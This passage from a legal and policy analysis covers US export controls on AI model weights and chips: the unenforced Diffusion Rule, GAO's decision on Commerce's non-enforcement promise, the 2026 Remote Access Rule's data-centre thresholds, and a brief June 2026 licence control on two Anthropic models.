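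It was not entirely clear how much of the rule BIS had promised not to enforce. Mondaq described the promise as covering the requirements that fell due on 15 May 2025, which on a strict reading left out the security standards due in January 2026. But those standards were a condition of an exception to the licence requirement, and it would have made little sense to enforce the condition without the requirement. GAO treated the promise as covering the whole rule.

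The uncertainty was worse for chips, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten older chip controls as well as adding new ones. Morrison Foerster noted that companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that merely confirmed earlier BIS guidance were still valid. BIS was still clearing this up on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that its licence requirement for companies with headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country, in force since November 2023, continued to apply to their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Developers did not have this problem with weights, because BIS had never controlled them as such before January 2025.

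### Whether a promise not to enforce is itself a rule

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule, and a disapproved rule has no force. If the announcement fell outside the Act, Commerce could suspend a regulation by press release and Congress would have no vote under these procedures.

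GAO asked Commerce for its views in December, received them on 30 January 2026 and issued decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026. It treated the announcement as two separate acts, the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce.

GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet open to review because Commerce had not made a rule that Congress could disapprove. Commerce would have had to take several steps to remove the existing rule from the regulations. It told GAO that it had taken none of them, and GAO knew of none.

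The refusal to enforce was different, because Commerce had already put it into practice. The Congressional Review Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make regulations. That definition covers an agency statement, of general or particular applicability and future effect, that implements law or policy or describes the agency's procedures. GAO checked each element:

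- Commerce had made the statement under its own statutory powers, and had not merely passed on a decision by the President.
- The statement applied to everyone subject to the Diffusion Rule.
- It dealt with what Commerce would do from then on and did not judge past conduct.
- It changed policy, because Commerce had decided in advance not to use its enforcement powers for an entire rule. It also told staff how to do their jobs, which made it a statement of agency practice.

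### Commerce's defence

Commerce mainly argued that the announcement was not a final agency action. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Under that decision's test, an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce said it was beginning a process that would end with a new rule.

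GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party may sue, which has no bearing on when Congress may review a rule. It still asked whether the announcement was only a step towards something else, and compared it with two GAO decisions from May 2024. In one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published draft guidance, asked for comments and planned to revise the draft. GAO found that the draft guidance was not a rule. In the other, Commerce had announced how it would judge applications for funding and argued that only its later decisions on each application were final. GAO disagreed, because the funding announcement had settled the criteria.

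On this comparison, the promise not to enforce looked settled. Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments on it, and could not point to any procedure that might change it. The promise was temporary because it was due to end when Commerce repealed the rule, but that did not make it provisional.

Commerce also argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion, as every enforcement agency must. This was an argument for the Congressional Review Act's exception for rules on an agency's organisation, procedure or practice that do not substantially affect anyone outside the agency. The Act's other two exceptions clearly did not apply. One covers rules addressed to a particular, identified party, and this announcement applied to a whole industry. The other covers internal management and personnel matters such as leave and benefits.

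Commerce cited two earlier GAO decisions in its favour. One concerned the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. The other, from 2023, concerned the Department of Homeland Security's ending of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while they awaited proceedings. GAO found that neither action was a rule Congress could review, because neither changed the migrants' rights and obligations, which were set by immigration law.

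GAO distinguished these cases, as well as a 2024 case that supported the same conclusion. That case concerned the Education Department's decision not to penalise student borrowers for missed payments for twelve months. The borrowers still owed the money, interest continued to build up, and penalties would return at the end of the year, so the department had changed only the timing of enforcement. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the Diffusion Rule's licence requirements for everyone and did not expect ever to apply them.

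GAO found a closer match in its January 2026 decision about the National Credit Union Administration, which had told certain credit unions in a press statement that they no longer had to report overdraft fee income. GAO had found that this changed the credit unions' obligations. GAO also cited a letter in which Commerce claimed a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" for its own decision. That claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that the decision had little effect on anyone outside the agency.

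The credit union case is an imperfect match because the Administration had withdrawn the reporting duty, whereas GAO itself said that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". Commerce could therefore argue that exporters' obligations had not changed, just as those of the migrants and the student borrowers had not. GAO answered that an agency can affect people substantially by changing the basis on which it judges compliance, even when the underlying law stays the same. The cases are easier to reconcile if the distinction is between deciding individual cases and refusing to consider any. When the Department of Homeland Security ended its programme, it went back to judging cases one by one. Commerce ruled out every case in advance, which is close to a repeal for a company deciding whether to apply for a licence.

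GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the announcement to Congress before it could take effect, but GAO had no power to order BIS to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Congress could have passed a resolution of disapproval, but President Trump would have had to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have had to override his veto. Even a successful resolution would have struck down only the blanket promise not to enforce the rule. BIS could still have declined to pursue each violation, case by case.

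### What companies had to reckon with

Commerce confirmed to GAO that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete. In April 2026, the Code still contained the licence requirement for weights, the licence exception and the red flag about training models for foreign customers. An exporter reading those provisions would have found nothing to show that BIS was not enforcing them.

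The practical risk was low but long-lasting. Under the general federal statute of limitations, the government has five years from a violation to begin civil penalty proceedings, and the limit for most federal crimes is also five years. Kessler's instruction bound BIS staff only for as long as he or a successor chose to keep it. A company that sent controlled weights to an ineligible recipient in June 2025 would have been at risk of enforcement until June 2030, well into the next presidential term.

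The penalties could also be large. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum civil fine for exporting a model copy sold for $50 million would have been $100 million. It is unclear how BIS would have valued a copy that a developer sent to a server abroad without charging anyone. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

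The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A cautious developer would check whether each transfer qualified for License Exception AIA, avoid transfers that did not, and keep a record of both. Many American developers could have done this at little cost, because AIA covered their own servers in most countries. Turning away foreign customers who wanted a copy of the weights would have cost more, since BIS would have been inclined to refuse any licence application.

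Companies also had a contractual reason for caution. Lenders, investors and large customers often require a company to promise that it complies with all export control laws, and BIS could not release a company from that promise by declining to punish violations.

### The formal repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the Remote Access Rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later as document 2026-23529. Most of the rule concerns new limits on chips and on remote access to data centres, and the repeal comes last in its summary. BIS wrote there that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule and was now formalising the rescission it had announced in May 2025.

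Those two statements describe the rule's history, not what was wrong with it. The summary gives no reason specific to weights, such as that 10^26 operations was a poor threshold, that open models had made the control pointless, or that licences were the wrong way to prevent theft. In its list of main changes, BIS described the repeal as ending the worldwide chip licence and "other regulatory changes" made by the Diffusion Rule, a phrase that must include ECCN 4E091.

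BIS (2026) mentioned neither the Diffusion Rule nor model weights in its press release. It did disclose, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it.

Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster set out what BIS removed and what it kept:

| Provision of the regulations | What it did | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
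| ECCN 4E091 | Listed closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations | Removed |
| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US control to such weights made abroad on US-designed chips | Removed |
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Required a licence or exception for every destination | Replaced by requirements for particular countries and uses |
| License Exception AIA | Allowed exports of chips and weights to companies from listed countries | Removed |
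| License Exception Low Processing Performance | Allowed small chip orders | Removed |
| Data Center Validated End User authorisation | Let vetted operators receive chips without a licence for each shipment | Removed |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Allows some exports connected with making advanced chips | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of section 734.9(h) | Puts advanced chips made abroad with US technology under US control wherever they go | Kept |

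BIS could have ended the whole weights control by deleting one entry, ECCN 4E091. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, section 734.9(l) covered only foreign-made items "specified in ECCN 4E091", and the licence exception, review policy and security duties for weights also depended on that entry.

By keeping the last provision in the table, BIS separated jurisdiction over chips from jurisdiction over the weights trained on them, which it had linked in January 2025. If a French company trains a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, the chips are still under US jurisdiction, and BIS can limit where they go and who uses them. The weights are no longer under US jurisdiction, at least under the foreign direct product rule, so the company can copy them to Brazil or sell them there without US permission.

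Unpublished technology in the United States falls under the Export Administration Regulations whether or not it is on the control list. Without ECCN 4E091, the unpublished weights of an American model would normally be EAR99, the residual class for which most exports need no licence. The developer still could not send them to an embargoed country or to a recipient on a US restricted list.

BIS repealed the control through an interim final rule, without first publishing a proposal, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It had issued the Diffusion Rule the same way, which the industry criticised at the time. The use of this procedure suggests that procedural requirements did not cause the eighteen-month wait, since BIS could apparently have published a short rule in the summer of 2025 that only removed the Diffusion Rule. Instead, it left the old text in place until it had a replacement.

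### A copy of the weights in Mumbai

A hypothetical US lab has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Such a case is realistic because Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above the threshold by the summer of 2025. In August 2025, the lab copies the weights to an Indian cloud company's servers in Mumbai without applying for a licence. The company's staff can access the weights.

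AIA would have covered a copy on the lab's own servers in Mumbai, but not one held by an Indian company. This transfer therefore needed a licence, which BIS would have been inclined to refuse.

The lab therefore violated the regulations in August 2025, although BIS had publicly promised not to act. The cloud company may also have been at risk. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who deals with an item knowing that it was exported in violation of the regulations can commit a violation too, and Wiley Rein notes that this applies to people outside the United States. If the Indian company knew about the missing licence, it could have committed a violation by running the model.

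The lab would have had a good defence against criminal charges, which require a wilful violation, because it could argue that it had relied on a public announcement by the agency in charge. The argument would have been weaker against civil penalties, which BIS can impose without proving intent. Commerce had also said only that it would not enforce the rule, not that such exports were legal.

Both sides could have used GAO's May 2026 decision, even though it came after the lab had acted. GAO confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect, so the lab could no longer plausibly claim that the press release had repealed it. The government could add that, in GAO's view, Commerce's promise had to go to Congress before taking effect. The lab could answer that GAO also found Commerce was operating as though it had already rescinded the rule, and that it would be unfair to punish a company for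 doing the same.

From 19 November 2026, the lab could send the same weights to the same servers without a licence. The repeal did not make the earlier transfer lawful. BIS made the new rule effective on publication, and its summary does not backdate the change. In *United States v. Hark*, a 1944 case about wartime price controls, the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute people for violating a regulation it had since revoked, because the statute that made the violation a crime was still in force, as the Export Control Reform Act is now.

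The government could therefore bring a case over the Mumbai copy until August 2030, which gives the administration that takes office in January 2029 about nineteen months to act. That administration seems very unlikely to bring one, because it would have to punish conduct that two successive policies had tolerated, under a rule that BIS had never enforced. BIS has shown more interest in old violations of its chip controls. According to Holland & Knight, BIS used the Remote Access Rule to tell companies to report themselves if they had read an earlier control on chips for Chinese-owned customers too narrowly.

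The date also depends on whether the lab sent updated versions after August 2025. Leaving the file in Mumbai was not a new export, but sending an updated version was, and each new export started its own five-year period. If the lab sent the cloud company a new version every month until the repeal, the government could penalize the last export until November 2031.

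## What replaced the rule: limits on chips and data-centre access

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and the Commerce Department handled AI exports through guidance, deals with particular governments and a narrow rule on sales to China. The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 then added a worldwide control on foreign data centres. Most of these measures depend on who receives the chips and where, and the November rule also depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to companies from certain countries. None of them depends on the number of operations used to train a model.

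### Three guidance documents in May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued three documents explaining how it would apply existing controls. The first, its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, applied to anyone in any country who used a listed chip.

The second concerned foreign cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to such a company if the supplier knew they would be used to train models for a business based in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS relied on older controls against supporting weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, reasoning that a trained model could serve either. It set no minimum model size, so the need for a licence depended on what the supplier knew about the customer.

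The third document dealt with diversion, the rerouting of chips to buyers who could not lawfully receive them. It listed warning signs, such as a buyer who would not say where it planned to install the chips. It also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 10 megawatts would power roughly 7,000 of them.

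### Deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration negotiated directly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had both faced caps under the Diffusion Rule. In November 2025 Commerce authorised exports to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At 54,000 TPP a chip, that is about 1.9 billion TPP for each company, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country.

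BIS went further for the UAE in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), it still required a licence for advanced chips going to the country but exempted recipients on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI) and any Emirati company that BIS approves individually. G42 and its cloud business Core42 received approval for 270 days, after which they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval like other companies.

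Commerce's stated reasons were the UAE's long cooperation against Iran and its investment in the United States, as Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reports. These reasons had little to do with computing. The UAE became the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their control lists. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

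### H200 sales to China

The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 moved some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review. It covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set ceiling. Nvidia's H200 meets the TPP limit at 15,832, but the newer B200 exceeds it at about 36,000.

Applicants must also meet conditions that BIS set out in the Federal Register. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send 200,000 to China, and the limit would stop rising once American customers moved on to newer chips. The maker must also show that Chinese orders will not reduce the factory capacity available for American ones, and the chips must pass testing in the United States before export.

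Another condition requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so that nobody BIS has barred can use the chips remotely. BIS was therefore already treating rented computing power as a risk ten months before the Remote Access Rule.

### A withdrawn draft and a gap in enforcement

Commerce also drafted a broader licensing scheme for AI chips, but withdrew it in March 2026 without publishing it. That left the older licence requirements, which covered destinations in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were in none of these groups, and National Law Review notes that all four had become leading importers of advanced AI chips.

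A Chinese company's subsidiary in one of those countries was supposed to need a licence anyway, under the November 2023 requirement. But the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement out of section 744.23 of the regulations for the most powerful chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a seller could reasonably have wondered whether the moved requirement still applied.

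BIS closed this gap with its guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. It also covered only sales to Chinese-owned companies. Most of the industry thought a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a customer in Shanghai.

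### The new control in section 744.24

The Remote Access Rule mainly targets that arrangement. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved.

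A small amount of hardware exceeds the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are enough, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks are also enough, as are four GB300 racks. Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, fewer chips will reach it with each new generation.

The count includes only the computing power that restricted companies use. A data centre in Norway with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is therefore outside section 744.24, but one with 1,000 H100s would be covered if it rented 800 of them to a Beijing company. BIS appears to add together the computing power used by all restricted customers, so four Chinese start-ups renting 200 H100s each would also put a data centre over the threshold.

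BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. It also set aside the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content from US control. According to Morrison Foerster, a covered chip of US origin therefore stays covered inside a foreign-made server. The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it, though older restrictions on particular users would still apply.

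### Linked data centres and indirect customers

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over linked sites. BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. If a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each of Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok, each site on its own is at about half the threshold, but if the three are linked, their combined 1,200 chips are well over it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest, which would presumably mean giving up some of the flexibility that cloud customers pay for.

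Katten points out that the control also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Singaporean AI company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Shanghai bank, the location of the bank's headquarters matters, even though the bank never uses the chips itself. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary use of a model through an API. A Singaporean company serving a chatbot to Chinese businesses could be indirectly providing them with computing power, and BIS had put no new restriction on API access under the Diffusion Rule.

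According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre with covered chips already installed needs BIS's authorisation if it later starts providing restricted companies with more than the threshold, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale adds that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

### What a supplier must find out

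The licence requirement depends on the supplier's knowledge, which in export control law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's records of customer checks and to be able to produce them. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from escaping the controls through restructurings or spin-offs.

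If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change to a restricted use needs authorisation.

A data-centre operator may not have the records its supplier needs. Its customer might be a reseller whose own customers the operator doesn't know, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to information about them. The operator would then have to renegotiate the contract or drop the reseller, or its supplier would need a licence.

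Under an "is informed" provision, BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or places, even if the company had no reason for suspicion.

### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied, so they depend on how quickly BIS decides. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

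BIS did not define "significant" here, though WilmerHale thinks it means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. One unclear case is a contract signed in October 2026 for servers that start running in January 2027.

### The exception for recommender systems

According to WilmerHale, BIS exempts data centres whose restricted customers use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter files a report. BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A Chinese shopping app could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to decide which shoes to show its users. If it also used some of those chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exception, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

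Whether the exception applies depends on what the customer runs, which the operator often cannot see. A customer could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. BIS requires a report, but a report based on the customer's word would not reveal the switch. To get better evidence, the operator would have to monitor the customer's work.

### An older control with a 50 percent test

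BIS also declared that some of these arrangements had needed a licence all along. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from 2023, requires a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" based in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had violated the requirement to disclose the violations voluntarily.

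The two controls overlap without matching:

| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 3,000 | Applies | Applies |
| 5,000 H100s | 1,000 | Does not apply | Applies |
| 600 H100s | 400 | Applies | Does not apply |
| 5,000 H100s | 600 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

National Law Review mocks the idea that this prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The 2023 text partly supports the critics. BIS's example was a China-based cloud provider operating abroad, which suggests that BIS was thinking about who runs the servers. The words "for an entity" can have the wider meaning, and an example doesn't set the limits of a rule. But a company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 could also point to BIS's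 earlier advice that the regulations did not cover selling computing capacity. The position became more confused after January 2025, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the requirement to a provision that BIS then said it would not enforce.

### Countries where the chips need a licence anyway

BIS requires a licence for the five countries it singled out as likely places for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the data centre's customers are. To stay exempt, American-owned companies must file monthly reports with detailed product information, and they must still comply with section 744.24. An American cloud company in Johor can buy H100s without a licence for Malaysia, but it needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer.

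The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export control status among the possible consequences.

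Holland & Knight counts the UAE as a sixth country with a new licence requirement, subject to an exception for preapproved entities, while most other law firms list only five countries. BIS probably carried over its UAE rule of July 2026, which has the same structure. When BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement, it went back to requiring licences for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE had left D:4 in July, so without its own entry the requirement would no longer have covered it. If BIS did carry the rule over, little has changed for Emirati buyers.

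BIS also tightened its rules on chips that foreign factories make to another company's design, since a Chinese company that can't buy or rent Nvidia chips might have its own made. Factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and which ones they can use depends on where the designer is based. Holland & Knight notes that designers in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", which will disrupt orders from those BIS hasn't already approved.

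### Capacity compared with total operations

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is based on how many operations a group of chips can perform each second, whereas the 10^26 threshold is based on the total number performed during training. A group of chips below the TPP threshold could therefore still exceed 10^26 operations if it ran for long enough.

Dividing the TPP by the length of each operation in bits gives trillions of operations a second. For 16-bit operations, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 35 percent utilisation, that leaves about 2.6 × 10^17 useful operations a second. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations a year and would need about 12 years to reach 10^26.

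The answer does not depend much on the assumptions. The chips would need about six years with 8-bit operations, and a little over four at their full rated 16-bit speed, which no real training run reaches. A restricted company that stays under the threshold at one data centre therefore can't, in any useful time, train a model there that the weights control would have covered.

The table compares this with two limits from the Diffusion Rule, at 35 percent utilisation.

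| Limit | TPP | H100s, about | Operations a year | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24 threshold | 12 million | 758 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 12 years |
| Low-volume exception, one year's allowance | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.4 years |
| Basic cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 5.5 × 10^26 | About two months |

WilmerHale concludes from the first two numbers that more companies will trigger the new threshold than the old one, but the two limits cover different people. The low-volume exception limited how much each buyer in a capped country could receive in a year, regardless of who used the chips. A buyer who took the full allowance at the start of every year would have had about 5,100 H100s by the third year, and could have reached 10^26 operations after about two years and ten months. Section 744.24 limits how much computing power restricted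 companies can use at any one time, and unused computing power does not carry over to the next month. So a Polish company with only Polish customers has more freedom than before, while a Malaysian company with large Chinese customers has less.

A company could still train a strong model under a capacity limit this low. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. On 758 H100s at 35 percent utilisation, DeepSeek-R1 would take about five months and Kimi K2.5 a little over eight. Both Chinese companies would also have needed computing power for experiments, but neither final training run would have required a data centre above the threshold if the company had been willing to wait that long.

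A customer could also rent from several operators. Ten unconnected data centres, each just under 12,000,000 TPP, would together perform 10^26 operations in about 14 months. The customer would have to connect them to train one model on all of them, and they might then count as linked. It would not need to connect them to answer users' questions or generate training data.

Capacity is much easier for an operator to check than training operations, because the operator knows how many chips it has rented to whom before the customer starts work. Counting training operations would require it to know what the chips are doing. The drawback is that the capacity threshold also covers work that trains nothing, and BIS had to write the recommender exception to allow some of it.

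### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The main legal dispute concerns the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and over some activities of Americans. A foreign data centre that rents out time on its chips does not send its customer an item. BIS reached this conclusion in its earlier advice on cloud computing.

BIS answers that it is still regulating chips. An in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use, so BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips stay in the same rack. BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by The Vanguard USA. In its press release, BIS presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

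WilmerHale doubts that this covers everything in the rule, because BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that non-Americans provide abroad. It also points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud services. The bill has had some support from both parties but has not become law. The lobbying suggests that BIS may have lacked this power, though an agency can also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, to avoid litigation.

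BIS's argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will serve restricted companies. That is an ordinary export with a prohibited end use, which BIS has regulated for decades. The argument is weaker when an operator with chips already installed takes on a new Chinese customer, because it then depends on calling the new contract a transfer. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline. An operator that has served the same customer since 2024 has changed nothing, so there is no transfer to license, and WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The threat of future export restrictions suggests that BIS could respond by refusing to let that operator buy more chips, which is clearly within its power.

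A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted BIS's work under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that companies normally use to challenge a regulation. A data centre could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers, but probably only in a harder kind of lawsuit or when defending itself against a penalty, and few operators that depend on Nvidia chips will want to test that argument.

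### Reactions since November 2026

Much of the early published response has come from law firms advising clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the rule the most significant expansion of advanced computing controls so far under the Trump administration. Morrison Foerster advised clients to consider objecting, directly or through trade associations, to the threshold and to how BIS adds up linked sites. WilmerHale took the statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

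The Vanguard USA reported that, the week before BIS published, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These records would help suppliers with their checks and might help Malaysia answer a charge of tolerating evasion. But they would not show who rents the chips, which section 744.24 depends on.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on data centres that US companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow. Any such restriction would apply to the companies that BIS exempted from the licence requirement in the five countries.

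## A control on two named models in June 2026

Five months before BIS took ECCN 4E091 off the control list, the Commerce Department put two AI models under export control by name. This is control by designation, in which the government tells the owner of a particular product that exporting it now requires a licence. With a compute trigger, the government instead publishes a general threshold in advance, and developers work out which of their models cross it.

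On 12 June 2026, Commerce imposed a control on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the control on 30 June.

### The directive and the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

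At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas as well as to a customer in Toronto. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, Reuters reported in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

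Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, and left its other models running. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

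Lutnick lifted the control in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the control on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

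In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own post, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The government could send another letter if Anthropic broke these promises, but it is unclear what else would happen. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad, so the government kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended.

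### Two accounts of the reason

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He gave no facts to support this, and Anthropic says the only evidence it received from the government was verbal. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks, who had left the government by then, did not publish the evidence either.

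Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the official account at a House hearing in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI, another part of Commerce, does those evaluations. He did not cite a published assessment.

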